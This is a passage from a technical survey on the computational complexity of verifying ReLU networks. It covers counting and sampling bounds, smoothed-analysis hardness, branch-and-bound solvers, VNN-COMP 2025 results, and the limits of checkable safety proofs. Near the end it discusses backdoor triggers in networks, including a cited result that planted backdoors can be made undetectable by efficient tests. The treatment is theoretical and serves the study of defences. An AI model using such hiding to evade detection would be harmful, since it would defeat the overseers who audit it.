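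But single units are hard only when their weights have many digits. If a unit has n inputs and the absolute values of its weights add up to W, an algorithm can go through the inputs one at a time and count how many assignments give each possible sum, which takes about n × W steps. For a unit with a thousand inputs and integer weights no larger than 127, that is at most about 127 million steps. The formula networks are hard even though their weights are all 1 or -1, because the difficulty comes from how the units interact.

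### Gaussian inputs

A single unit is easy if its inputs are independent standard Gaussians. The sum z = w·x + b is then also Gaussian, with mean b and a standard deviation equal to the length |w| of the weight vector, and the average has a closed form:

E[ReLU(z)] = b × Φ(b/|w|) + |w| × φ(b/|w|)

where φ is the bell curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of a point. For weights 1, 2 and 3 and b = -2, this gives about 0.70. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so a network with one hidden layer and a linear output is also easy, however many units it has.

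This depends on the inputs being Gaussian, since continuous inputs alone don't make the problem easy. Martin Dyer and Alan Frieze proved in 1988 that it is #P-hard to compute the volume of the part of a cube on one side of a plane. That volume is the probability that a weighted sum of uniform inputs reaches a threshold.

With Gaussian inputs, the problem becomes #P-hard at two hidden layers. Ramps in the first layer turn each input into an almost perfect random bit, so units in the second layer receive combinations of values that are no longer Gaussian. Two of these units compute the knapsack difference.

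Pilipovsky, Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistic Verification of ReLU Neural Networks via Characteristic Functions*, run into this difficulty when they try to carry a whole probability distribution through a network. They have an exact formula for how one ReLU unit changes the distribution of its input. To combine units, they multiply their characteristic functions (the Fourier transforms of their distributions), which is valid only if the units are independent. Units that share inputs usually aren't. For example, ReLU(x) and ReLU(-x) are never both positive, and they add up to |x|. If x is a standard Gaussian, this sum has a variance of about 0.36, but treating the units as independent would give 0.68.

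### Relative error

Many uses don't require an exact average, but even estimating it to within a relative error of, say, 10% is NP-hard in the worst case, much as it is for the maximum output. The estimate must be 0 if and only if the true average is 0, so on a formula network we can use it to tell whether the formula is satisfiable. With continuous inputs, the average for an unsatisfiable formula can be slightly above 0, but steeper ramps can make the average for a satisfiable formula larger by any factor we choose.

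Efficient randomized methods don't seem able to guarantee a bound on relative error either. Baluta and colleagues point out that such a method would imply NP = RP, where RP is the class of problems that efficient randomized algorithms can solve with errors in only one direction. Most theorists think the two classes differ.

Approximate counting is still much easier than exact counting. In the 1980s, Larry Stockmeyer showed that an efficient randomized algorithm can count solutions to within any chosen percentage if it can call a solver for NP problems. By Toda's theorem, an efficient algorithm that could call an exact counter would be able to solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, not only those in NP.

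One way to estimate the number of satisfying assignments is to add random parity conditions to the formula, such as "an even number of x1, x4 and x7 are true". Each condition removes about half of the remaining assignments. If a solver finds ten left after twenty conditions, the original number was probably around 10 × 2^20, or about ten million. Repeating this with fresh conditions makes the estimate reliable.

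Baluta and colleagues built NPAQ, a tool that applies this idea to binarized networks. They tested it on 1,056 counting problems about 84 trained models with 6,280 to 51,410 parameters, and it solved 97.1% of the problems within 24 hours each. They report that its running time doesn't depend on the size of the true count, so rare events take no longer than common ones. This is consistent with the worst-case theorem, because SAT solvers are often fast on practical formulas. But these networks are tiny by current standards, and the method requires writing the whole network as a logical formula.

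Perceptrons, which are single units, are an exception to the NP-hardness result. Barceló and colleagues note that a perceptron's count has an efficient deterministic approximation to within any chosen relative error, because knapsack counting has one. The argument from satisfiability doesn't apply to knapsack counting, because we can tell whether any subset fits by checking the empty one. Exact counting is #P-complete for both perceptrons and deep networks, but unless NP = RP, only perceptron counts can be approximated this well efficiently.

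### Additive error and sampling

The problem becomes easy if the error only has to be small in absolute size. If a network's outputs are between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that sampling with N independent inputs is off by ε or more:

Pr[error ≥ ε] ≤ 2 × exp(-2Nε^2)

For an error below 0.01 with 99% confidence, the right-hand side must be at most 0.01, which takes about 26,500 runs. Increasing the confidence to 99.9999% raises the number of runs to about 72,500, whereas cutting the error to 0.001 multiplies it by a hundred.

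The bound on the number of runs doesn't depend on the network's size or its number of inputs, though each run takes longer on a larger network. The bound holds even for a network built to encode a hard formula or a factoring problem. Sampling can therefore estimate the average output of any network to within a fixed additive error, with a small chance of failure.

Exact counting was slow in experiments by Marzari and colleagues. Their counter runs a verifier twice on a box of inputs, once to look for an input that violates the property and once to look for one that satisfies it. If it finds both, it cuts the box in half and repeats this on each half. It then adds up the sizes of the boxes in which every input violates the property. On networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 units, this took more than three hours. With five inputs, it hadn't finished after 24 hours.

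They also offer a randomized method, CountingProVe, which repeatedly cuts the box in half and keeps one half at random, until the remaining piece is small enough to count exactly. It then scales up that count. For the same two-input networks, it gave intervals about three percentage points wide, with at least 99% confidence, in 34 to 45 minutes.

By Hoeffding's inequality, about 11,800 random runs give an interval as wide as CountingProVe's with the same confidence, and networks this small can do them almost instantly. CountingProVe uses 1.5 million samples to choose where to cut. It has an advantage over the exact counter because it accepts a looser answer, and plain sampling has the same advantage with much less computation.

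In *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Marzari and Marchesini (2026) use sampling to estimate what share of a recurrent network's possible hidden states leads to a bad action. The hidden state is the information the network carries from one step to the next. They prove that computing this share exactly is #P-hard, and instead estimate it to within an additive error ε with confidence 1 - δ. They also conclude that an exact answer is infeasible for any non-trivial policy of this kind, but their worst-case theorem does not support such a broad claim.

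Marzari and Marchesini's work also shows that the sampling guarantee applies only to the distribution the samples come from. Hidden states drawn uniformly at random include many that the system could never reach, so the estimate can be accurate for that distribution but wrong for the reachable states. Marzari and Marchesini train a classifier to recognise the reachable states, so their result also depends on the classifier.

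### Sampling without randomness

Sampling relies on random numbers and occasionally fails. Nobody knows whether an efficient deterministic algorithm could achieve the same additive error for every network. ReLU networks can compute logic gates, with ReLU(x + y - 1) for "and" and 1 - x for "not", so such an algorithm could also estimate what fraction of inputs any Boolean circuit accepts. Finding an efficient deterministic algorithm for this estimate is a central open problem in derandomization, the study of when algorithms can do without random numbers. Finding one would prove that P = BPP, where BPP is the class of yes-or-no problems that efficient randomized algorithms solve with a small chance of error.

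Most complexity theorists expect that P = BPP. Impagliazzo and Avi Wigderson proved in 1997 that this is true if some problem solvable in exponential time needs circuits of exponential size. That assumption is plausible, but nobody has proved it.

A single fixed list of test inputs can be enough to estimate the average output of every network up to a given size. For example, a million bits can describe about 2^1,000,000 networks with outputs between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality implies that a list of 3.5 billion random inputs would almost certainly estimate the average of every one to within 0.01. In principle, someone could fix such a list once and never use randomness again. But finding one without random choices is hard, since testing a candidate directly would mean checking it against every network.

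This matters less for practical safety testing, because random numbers are easy to generate and testers can easily make the chance of an unlucky sample smaller than the chance of a hardware fault. A deterministic algorithm that matched the additive error of sampling for arbitrary networks would be a theoretical breakthrough, but it would not help with rare failures.

### Rare events

If the probability of catastrophe is one in a billion, an estimate of 0 meets the target of an additive error below 0.01. The same estimate would also meet the target if the probability were one in a thousand. If none of 26,500 runs ends in catastrophe, we can conclude with 99% confidence only that the probability is below about one in 5,750.

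If each run has about a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe, a billion runs will produce about one on average, but there is a 37% chance of seeing none. A 99% chance of seeing at least one takes about 4.6 billion runs. Estimating the probability to within 10% of its true value, with 99% confidence, takes roughly 660 billion. In general, the number of runs needed for a given relative error is proportional to 1/p, where p is the probability of the event.

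Baluta and colleagues chose approximate counting over sampling because some of the security failures they want to measure are rare. Sampling needs too many runs to give a relative-error guarantee for rare failures.

Sometimes it is faster to prove that the probability is exactly zero than to bound it. Marzari and colleagues tested CountingProVe on ACAS Xu, a family of 45 small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. For one network and property, CountingProVe took 245 minutes to place the violation rate between 0 and 2.54%, while an ordinary verifier proved in 74 seconds that there were no violations.

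## Exact verification away from the worst case: noisy weights and solver tests

Verification is coNP-complete, yet an ordinary verifier proved in 74 seconds that one of the ACAS Xu networks never violates a safety property. This may be because hard networks are fragile, meaning that a slight change to their weights makes them easy to verify, or because they are rare among the networks people train. A recent theorem rules out fragility as a general explanation, and tests of solvers on trained networks give some evidence about rarity.

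### Noise on every weight

The hardness results are plausibly fragile because many of their proofs depend on exact values. Sälzer and Lange's one-layer network has a maximum of exactly n/2 when the formula is satisfiable, so tiny noise can push the maximum below the target. The width-4 networks of Bournez and colleagues contain numbers as small as 10^-134, far smaller than any realistic noise.

Smoothed analysis is a standard way to test whether hardness is fragile. An adversary picks the worst instance they can find, and random noise then slightly changes every number in it. Difficulty is an algorithm's average running time over the noise. If this average is polynomial whatever the adversary picks, a small random change to a hard instance usually produces an easy one. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced the method to explain why the simplex algorithm for linear programming is fast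 in practice, although it takes exponential time on some inputs.

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) applies smoothed analysis to verification. It adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every weight and constant, rounds each result to a fixed number of binary digits and clips it to between -2 and 2. The allowed inputs and the output threshold stay the same. The verifier must still be right about every noisy network, and only its running time is averaged.

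### A network that counts satisfied clauses

The proof needs a network whose maximum output is much lower when a formula is far from satisfiable. Inputs lie between 0 and 1, and r1, r2 and r3 are the three parts of a clause, as before. Four ReLU units per clause contribute

2/3 × [ReLU(r1 - 1/2) + ReLU(r2 - 1/2) + ReLU(r3 - 1/2)] - ReLU((r1 + r2 + r3)/3 - 1/3)

to the output. If the inputs are all 0 or 1, the contribution depends only on how many parts are true:

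| true parts | first three units, times 2/3 | fourth unit | contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

So each satisfied clause adds 1/3 and each unsatisfied clause adds nothing.

Fractional inputs can't do better. Let D be the sum of the distances from r1, r2 and r3 to the nearest whole number. The clause's contribution then simplifies to

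min((r1 + r2 + r3)/3, 1/3) - D/3

Now round every input to 0 or 1. If the rounded assignment satisfies the clause, the contribution before rounding was at most 1/3. If it doesn't, each part was at most 1/2 and equal to its own distance from 0, so r1 + r2 + r3 = D and the contribution was at most 0. Rounding therefore never lowers the output, and the maximum is

(m - u)/3

where m is the number of clauses and u is the smallest number that any assignment leaves unsatisfied. Setting every input to 1/2, which fooled the original Reluplex reduction, gives -1/6 per clause here.

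### Why the answer survives the noise

A single unsatisfied clause lowers the maximum by only 1/3, and noise could easily hide a drop that small in a large network. Soltanalian therefore uses Håstad's theorem, which implies that it is NP-hard to tell a satisfiable formula from one in which every assignment leaves at least a tenth of the clauses unsatisfied. The maximum is 20m/60 for a satisfiable formula and at most 18m/60 for the other kind, so a threshold of 19m/60 leaves a margin of m/60 on both sides.

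The noise changes at most 14m + 4 numbers. Soltanalian bounds how far the output can move per unit of change in each number, and these bounds sum to at most 23m. With σ = 2^-11, the average size of a change is about 0.0004, so the output shifts by at most about 0.009m on average, roughly half the margin of 0.0167m. Since the bound on the shift combines many independent changes, it is rarely far from its average, and the probability that noise reverses the answer is at most e^(-m/8). The construction uses at least 64 clauses, so this probability is less than 0.04%.

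The margin and the shift both grow in proportion to m, so the same noise level works for networks of every size. Soltanalian illustrates this with formulas built from copies of an eight-clause block. Each block covers every combination of signs for three variables, so any assignment leaves exactly one of its clauses unsatisfied. The bound guarantees the right answer in half of the trials at a noise level near 0.0011, whether the formula has one block or 128. If only one of the 128 blocks is unsatisfiable, that noise level falls to 0.0000085.

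Unless NP is contained in BPP, the class of problems that efficient randomized algorithms can solve, no exact verifier runs in expected polynomial time on all noisy instances, even for networks with one hidden layer. Someone with such a verifier could solve satisfiability by building the network for a formula, adding the noise and running the verifier, giving up if it took more than a hundred times its expected time. This would give the right answer about 98% of the time, so NP would be contained in BPP. If P = BPP, as most theorists expect, then P would equal NP.

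The paper is a single-author technical report from July 2026, and its author acknowledges making substantial use of language models to explore the proof and draft the text. But the expression for the maximum is easy to check by hand, and it matched a separate optimiser's results on 18 random formulas. Soltanalian also sketches a similar proof with graph networks like those of Froese and colleagues, so the conclusion probably doesn't depend on this construction.

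The theorem does not cover typical trained networks. The adversary still starts from a network that encodes a formula, and noise of 0.0005 on weights as large as 1 leaves them close to their original values. The theorem shows that hard networks are not isolated points among all possible weights, but training may never produce weights near them.

### Branch and bound

The evidence about trained networks comes from running solvers on them, and the best solvers use a method called branch and bound. Take a network with one input x between -1 and 1:

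y = ReLU(x) - ReLU(-x) - ReLU(x + 1) + 1

The output is always 0, because the first two terms add up to x and the third unit is always on. Suppose we want to prove that y never exceeds 0.1.

The crudest method gives each unit a range. The first unit is at most 1 and the other two are at least 0, so y is at most 2. This is too weak because it ignores the fact that all three units depend on the same x. Linear bounds keep track of x. The first unit never rises above the line (x + 1)/2, the second never falls below the line -x/2, and the third equals x + 1. Substituting these gives

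y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + x/2 - (x + 1) + 1 = 1/2

This is closer, but still not 0.1, so the solver branches. If x is at least 0, the first unit is on and the second is off, and if x is at most 0, the first is off and the second is on. In both branches y is exactly 0, which satisfies the property and completes the proof.

On a larger network, the solver repeats these steps. It closes a branch if the bounds prove the property there. Otherwise it splits the branch in two, either by fixing a unit as on or off or by cutting the input range in half. It also looks for an actual input that violates the property and stops if it finds one. In the worst case there are 2^k branches for k units, but fixing one unit often settles others, as it did here, and good bounds close most branches early.

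A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always returns a correct yes or no. Branch and bound is complete for ReLU networks because the network is linear once every unit is fixed as active or inactive. A program that computes linear bounds only once is incomplete because it sometimes has to return "unknown", but it can still be sound and fast on every network. The hardness theorems for exact verification apply only to complete verifiers.

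### Reluplex on aircraft networks

In 2017, Katz and colleagues tested their solver, Reluplex, on the 45 ACAS Xu networks, which advise an unmanned aircraft whether to turn. Each network has five inputs, six hidden layers and 300 ReLU units. Together, the 45 networks take up less than 3 MB and were meant to replace a lookup table of over 2 GB.

Reluplex extends the simplex algorithm. It first lets variables violate the ReLU equations, then repairs the violations one at a time, and splits on a unit only after five repairs to it. It solved each of eight simple test properties in at most 93 seconds, while the general-purpose logic solvers Z3 and CVC4 solved none of them in four hours.

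The realistic properties took longer. Two of them require that a network never report "clear of conflict" in certain situations where another aircraft is directly ahead. Reluplex proved both for 42 networks, in an average of 11 minutes per network for one property and 5 minutes for the other. A property about distant, slower aircraft took 110 hours in total for 41 networks, and Reluplex timed out on four more. The slowest proof took 50 hours. One search found a real fault after 11 hours, an input on which the network's output differed from the lookup table's.

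These times are long but far below the worst case. The 110 hours of proofs used about 1.5 million splits, whereas 300 units have 2^300 on/off patterns. Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting on about 10% of the units, the bounds fixed all the others.

### The 2025 competition

Solvers have improved greatly since then. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) compares seven tools on cloud machines of equal cost. Teams had to choose their settings before the final test sets became public. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150. Each benchmark had at most six hours, so a single instance typically got between 20 seconds and a few minutes.

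Three of the tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu instances within the limit of 116 seconds per instance. These included the properties and networks on which Reluplex had run out of time. Newer hardware probably explains part of the gain.

The overall winner was α,β-CROWN, which runs branch and bound with linear bounds on a graphics processor and tunes the slopes of the bounds as it goes. These are its results on seven of the benchmarks:

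| benchmark | parameters | inputs | proved safe | violation found | undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| safeNLP (sentence classifiers) | 4,000 | 30 | 433 | 647 | 0 |
| SAT ReLU (formula networks) | 100 to 35,000 | 2 to 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| MalBeWare (malware classifiers) | 102,000 to 1.5 million | about 4,000 | 131 | 19 | 0 |
| MetaRoom (indoor objects) | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | 94 | 5 | 1 |
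| CORA (simple image classifiers) | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 22 | 131 | 27 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 | 29 | 71 |

It did worst on the CIFAR-100 networks, leaving 35.5% of the instances undecided after 100 seconds. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed this benchmark, had removed the images that a single pass of linear bounds could verify, so the undecided share would be lower for randomly chosen images.

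The SAT ReLU networks encode random 3-SAT formulas, half of them satisfiable, with up to 100 variables, using a reduction like the ones in the hardness proofs. Three tools solved every instance. NP-hardness concerns how running time grows, so it is compatible with easy instances at this size. Proving safety can still be much harder than finding a violation. The tool PyRAT found a satisfying input for all 50 satisfiable formulas but proved unsatisfiability for only 9 of the 50 unsatisfiable ones.

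An instance that one solver cannot solve may be easy for another. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV* reports that in the 2022 competition, nnenum and PeregriNN performed about equally well on fully connected networks, but each solved many instances that the other did not. VNN-COMP scheduled its next round for 24 and 25 July 2026 in Lisbon, so newer results may have superseded the 2025 figures.

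### When "verified" isn't a proof

Some of the competition's answers contradict each other. On CIFAR-100, the tool NNV labeled 190 of 200 instances safe, while α,β-CROWN found violations in 29. If those violations are real, at least 19 of NNV's answers are wrong. NNV's developers say that one of its methods for larger networks gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the conflict.

SobolBox, which searches for violations by sampling and local optimisation, declared 795 of the 1,080 safeNLP instances safe. But α,β-CROWN proved only 433 of the 1,080 safe and found violations in the rest, contradicting at least 362 of SobolBox's answers. SobolBox's search seems to have missed many violations even though these networks have only 30 inputs.

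Kaulen and colleagues found inputs that violated a property on one machine but not on another, because the hardware rounded differently. They therefore scored the competition a second time, allowing an error of one in a million when checking violations. The number of wrong or unsupported answers rose from 62 to 495, mostly because of SobolBox, while α,β-CROWN had none either time. Katz and colleagues had already warned that Reluplex's floating-point arithmetic didn't guarantee soundness. The competition eventually aims to require solvers to output proofs of safety, which would let people check an answer without trusting the solver.

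### Training networks to be verifiable

Developers can avoid many hard instances by choosing which network to build. They need a network that does its job and that some verifier can check quickly, so the verifier doesn't have to be fast on every network.

One way to get such a network is to train it with interval bound propagation, the method that gave the bound of 2 in the example above. The developer pushes a whole box of inputs around each training example through the network and penalises the network if the resulting ranges allow a wrong label. Training then favours weights for which even crude bounds are enough. Verification is easier when most units stay on, or stay off, throughout the box, because the verifier never has to split on them. The competition's Relusplitter benchmark instead rewrites a network as an equivalent one in which more units can switch, which makes the same property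 harder to verify. The difficulty therefore depends on how the weights represent a function as well as on the function itself.

This kind of training can greatly reduce accuracy, because it limits how much small differences between inputs can change the network's output. In 2018, Sven Gowal and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier this way to withstand changes of up to 8/255 in every pixel. It misclassified about half of the unmodified test images, while good ordinary classifiers misclassify about 5%.

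The 2025 competition doesn't cleanly measure how much accuracy is lost by training networks to be verifiable. Its two image transformers for CIFAR-10 have accuracies of 59.78% and 62.21%. The more accurate one was trained with an interval penalty, but it also has more layers and was trained to withstand smaller input changes. The CORA benchmark includes both ordinary networks and networks trained to be verifiable, and the published totals combine their results.

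Another option is to restrict the architecture. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) study how to find the smallest set of input features that guarantees a prediction whatever values the other features take. For general networks, finding this set can take exponentially many calls to a verifier, and each call is an NP-hard problem. In a neural additive model, which adds up the outputs of separate networks that each read one feature, the number of calls grows linearly with the number of features. Such a model can't represent interactions between features, which can reduce its accuracy. Refaeli and colleagues prove that allowing interactions among even a fixed number of features makes the problem as hard as it is for general networks.

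### From small boxes to whole models

Solvers can now decide within minutes many local properties of networks with up to a few million parameters. A local property concerns a small region of inputs, such as all images that differ only slightly from a given photograph. Some of these regions are tiny, such as those in MetaRoom that cover camera movements of a hundredth of a millimetre.

Larger regions take longer to verify because more units can switch. Katz and colleagues checked whether an ACAS Xu network gives the same advice everywhere within a distance δ of a chosen input. For one input, the proof took 6 seconds at δ = 0.01, about 22 minutes at 0.05 and four hours at 0.1. They also tried to prove that small changes have little effect anywhere in the input space, but this requires comparing two copies of the network and worked only for small networks.

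Verifiers can handle broad input sets when the network has few inputs. The ACAS Xu properties cover wide ranges of speeds and angles, but the networks have only five inputs. The properties in the cersyve benchmark cover every state of a simple control system. The benchmark's networks have two to six inputs and a few thousand parameters, and α,β-CROWN solved all 12 instances.

Verifiers are much further from handling language models. In safeNLP, a language model converts a sentence into a list of numbers, and a classifier with 128 hidden units uses those numbers to label the sentence. The verifier checks only the classifier. Each property covers a box around the numbers for a set of automatically generated paraphrases, and a new paraphrase could fall outside the box. The competition's two image transformers have two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters, and the team that proposed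 them kept them small because transformers are hard to verify. The largest network in the competition, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, is still much smaller than a modern language model, and some of its properties involve changing a single pixel.

None of the benchmarks tests whether any prompt could make a language model give dangerous instructions. Nobody knows how to write that property in a form a verifier can check, and the same is true of whether an X-ray image shows a hairline fracture.

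## What the proofs rule out for explanations that can be checked

Every verifier in the competition worked from the weights alone. Someone who understands a network could make verification easier by supplying an explanation π for the program to check. Checking a satisfying assignment is far easier than finding one, but safety proofs for networks in general don't have this advantage unless NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists think is false.

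### From hardness to missing explanations

Let θ stand for a network's weights together with the property to check. A checker V reads θ and π, then accepts or rejects. The argument has six steps:

1. V runs in polynomial time, and the length of π is at most polynomial in the size of θ.
2. V is sound, so if it accepts any π for a network, that network is safe.
3. Suppose V also covers every network, meaning that each safe network has at least one π that V accepts.
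4. Then π is a certificate for the answer "safe", so deciding safety is in NP.
5. Deciding safety is coNP-hard, so every problem in coNP reduces to it and is also in NP. For example, the certificate for an unsatisfiable formula would be the π of the network built from it.
6. If all of coNP is inside NP, swapping yes and no in every problem puts all of NP inside coNP. The two classes are equal.

If NP and coNP differ, every sound and fast checker that reads short explanations fails to certify some safe networks. This holds whether the explanation π is a formal proof, a wiring diagram or a billion numbers that mean nothing to a person. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* likewise notes that, for logic circuits, a checker that covered every case and never accepted a false claim would exist only if NP = coNP.

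This result assumes NP ≠ coNP, which is slightly stronger than the earlier theorems' assumption of only P ≠ NP. If P = NP, then NP = coNP, but NP and coNP could be equal even if P ≠ NP.

Allowing an approximate bound on the worst output doesn't avoid the hardness. The maximum output of Froese and colleagues' graph network is either 0 or at least 1. An explanation that proved an upper bound within a factor of two of the maximum would have to prove a bound of 0 whenever the maximum is 0, which is the same coNP-hard problem.

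### Explanations of an exact average

Short proofs of exact averages fail for the same reason. On Boolean inputs, the average output of a formula network is 0 exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. A checker that could confirm every true claim that the average is 0 could therefore confirm that any unsatisfiable formula is unsatisfiable.

With continuous inputs, fractional values could make the average slightly positive even for an unsatisfiable formula. In *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, Wurm (2026) builds a network that avoids this. For each input z, two ReLU units compute 2(z - 1/2), clipped to the range [0, 1], and two more do the same for 2(1/2 - z). These are the values of the variable and its negation. For each clause, the network adds the three values and caps the sum at 1. The output M is the total over all clauses.

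M is the number of satisfied clauses at a Boolean input, and at any other input it is at most the number that would be satisfied after rounding the input. The input (1/2, 1/2), which gave the four contradictory clauses a total of 4 in the original Reluplex reduction, now gives 0.

A final unit outputs ReLU(M - (m - 1)), where m is the number of clauses. If the formula is unsatisfiable, M never exceeds m - 1, so the output is 0 everywhere. If some assignment satisfies the formula, the output is 1 at that assignment and positive at all inputs close enough to it. So the average output over inputs between 0 and 1 is 0 exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. The same is true for Gaussian inputs, because Wurm's bound on M holds for all real inputs.

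An explanation that guaranteed a relative error would face the same obstacle, but one that guaranteed only a fixed additive error would not.

For some safety questions, a short proof may not exist even when the network is unsafe. A backdoor is a hidden trigger, such as a small pattern added to an image, that makes a network give an output of an attacker's choice. Wurm proves that deciding whether a ReLU network has such a trigger, made from a fixed set of values, is complete for the level of the polynomial hierarchy just above NP and coNP. Exhibiting the trigger isn't enough to prove there is a backdoor, because the proof must also show that the trigger works on every input. Unless the hierarchy collapses, there isn't always a short proof that a network has a backdoor, or that it has none.

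### What the argument depends on

The argument uses soundness, coverage of every network and polynomial length, and it fails if any of them goes.

If soundness is not required, a program that accepts everything covers every safe network, but it is useless. A checker that rarely errs would be more interesting, but letting it toss coins and err with a small probability on each network is not enough. Ravi Boppana, Johan Håstad and Stathis Zachos proved in 1987 that the polynomial hierarchy would still collapse if unsatisfiable formulas had short proofs for such a checker. The checker would instead have to be wrong on particular networks, which ARC's heuristic arguments allow.

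If π can be any length, it can list every on/off pattern of the ReLU units, with a proof that each one allows no bad output.

The argument also assumes that π is one fixed string. In 1990, Carsten Lund and colleagues showed that a sufficiently powerful prover can convince a fast randomized checker of the exact number of satisfying assignments of any formula if the checker can instead ask a series of randomly chosen questions. The checker has only a tiny chance of accepting a wrong count. However, the known ways for the prover to answer the questions take exponential time in general.

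Designers of verification tools give up coverage more often than any other demand. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes an early method for training a network to be verifiable. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a program that bounds how fast a network's output can change, and formally proves the program correct. The proof is about the program, so it doesn't get longer for larger networks. It assumes exact real-number arithmetic, whereas actual networks use floating-point numbers. The program also can't confirm every robust network, because its bounds often overstate how fast the output can change.

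Some certification methods must miss cases whether or not NP = coNP. A ReLU network's decision boundary is made of flat pieces, but the points at a fixed distance from it can form a curve, such as an arc around a corner. *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (2023) proves that methods that can only certify regions with flat sides are therefore incomplete for ReLU networks.

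The NP-against-coNP argument is much less specific. It implies that some safe networks have no explanation that V accepts, but it doesn't identify them. For any single safe network, someone could write a new checker with that network's answer built in, so a network lacks a short explanation only relative to a given checker. The argument also doesn't show which networks training produces.

### The proofs that verifiers write

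Branch-and-bound verifiers can already output one kind of explanation, a proof that a network is safe. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes this proof as a tree that copies the verifier's search, with a list of numbers at the end of each branch. Multiplying the branch's linear constraints by these numbers and adding the results gives a contradiction, such as 0 ≤ -1. A separate program can check this with exact fractions, and *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) shows that the proof for each branch can be kept small.

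Such proofs are useful because verifiers have bugs. In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) tested popular verifiers on networks they had built and proved robust by hand, and found numerical problems and an implementation bug.

The length of the shortest proof in a given format is a lower bound on the running time of any solver that produces proofs in that format, as *Towards Understanding and Harnessing the Potential of Clause Learning* (2011) explains for satisfiability solvers. Such bounds can hold without unproven assumptions such as that NP and coNP differ. *Lower Bounds on the Size of General Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2021) credits Robert Jeroslow and Vašek Chvátal with finding integer programs (linear constraints on whole-number variables) for which every simple branch-and-bound tree is exponentially large.

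Jeroslow's example is easy to turn into a ReLU network. Take an odd number n of inputs between 0 and 1 that must add up to n/2, and let

y = |x1 - 1/2| + |x2 - 1/2| + ... + |xn - 1/2|

with two ReLU units for each absolute value. The property is that y never exceeds n/2 - 1/4.

A short proof shows that the maximum of y is low enough. Since y is convex, it reaches its maximum at a corner of the allowed region, where at most one input is a fraction. The inputs add up to a whole number plus a half, so exactly one of them is 1/2 and contributes nothing. The other n - 1 contribute 1/2 each, so the maximum is (n - 1)/2.

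A verifier that splits on units can use the linear bounds from the previous section for the units it hasn't split. Those bounds allow each unsplit absolute value to be 1/2 whatever the input is. Each split puts one input either above or below 1/2. No branch closes until more than half of the inputs are on the same side, because until then the bounds still allow y = n/2, with the inputs above 1/2 set to 1, those below set to 0, and the unsplit inputs chosen to make the total n/2. The tree has 6 branches for three inputs and about 4 × 10^29 for 101.

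The explanation in this example is two or three sentences long, but the verifier's format can't express it. General branch and bound, a more flexible format, proves Jeroslow's original integer program infeasible with one split. It can split on sums of variables, so it can divide the problem into a case where the total is at most (n - 1)/2 and a case where it is at least (n + 1)/2. Both cases contradict the required total of n/2.

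General branch and bound has limits too. *Sub-Exponential Lower Bounds for Branch-and-Bound with General Disjunctions via Interpolation* (Gläser and Pfetsch, 2023) constructs integer programs whose trees must grow roughly like 2^(L^(1/12)), where L is the length of the program. This eventually exceeds every polynomial, but the exponent is only about 3 when L is a million. The paper also proves that large trees are typical for certain random formulas whose clauses slowly lengthen as the number of variables grows. These results don't automatically apply to ReLU verifiers, because an integer split discards everything between two neighbouring whole numbers, while the two sides of a ReLU split meet at z = 0 and discard nothing.

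### An explanation can exist and be infeasible to find

The factoring network described earlier outputs 1 exactly when its input encodes a factor of N that is greater than 1 and below a bound B. If an output of 1 is forbidden, the network is safe when N has no such factor.

For N = 8,051 and B = 80, a good explanation is "83 × 97". The checker rebuilds the network from N and B to confirm that the weights match, then checks that 83 × 97 = 8,051 and that both 83 and 97 are prime. These steps take polynomial time. They show that the only factors of 8,051 are 1, 83, 97 and 8,051, so the network is safe.

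Every safe network in this family has an explanation of this kind, because the list of a number's prime factors is always short. The NP-versus-coNP argument therefore doesn't apply to the family. But if N is the product of two secret primes with about 300 digits each, no known method can find them on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time, although whoever chose the primes already has the explanation.

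A different style of explanation wouldn't avoid the difficulty. Suppose a fast program could find an acceptable π for every safe network in the family, in whatever format a sound checker accepts. Running it with a bound B would show whether N has a factor below B, since it would succeed only if there were none. Repeatedly halving the range would then find the smallest factor in about a thousand runs, so the program would provide a fast way to factor N.

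Attackers can exploit the gap between an explanation existing and anyone being able to find it. Wurm discusses a result by Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant a backdoor in a network so that no efficient test can tell it from an honestly trained one. The attacker knows why the network misbehaves, but nobody else can work it out. This is more worrying than a worst-case theorem because it concerns networks that look like ordinary trained ones, although it requires someone to plant the backdoor.

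Explanations can also be hard for a verifier to find without any cryptography. In one construction by Troxell and colleagues, the first layer applies

t + ReLU(α - x) + ReLU(x - β)

to each input x. This equals the constant t whenever x is between α and β. The rest of the network then receives the same numbers for every input in the box, so its output can't change, however large and complicated it is. A person who looks at the first layer can see this, but Troxell and colleagues can make the rest of the network as deep and wide as they like to test whether a verifier gets lost in it.

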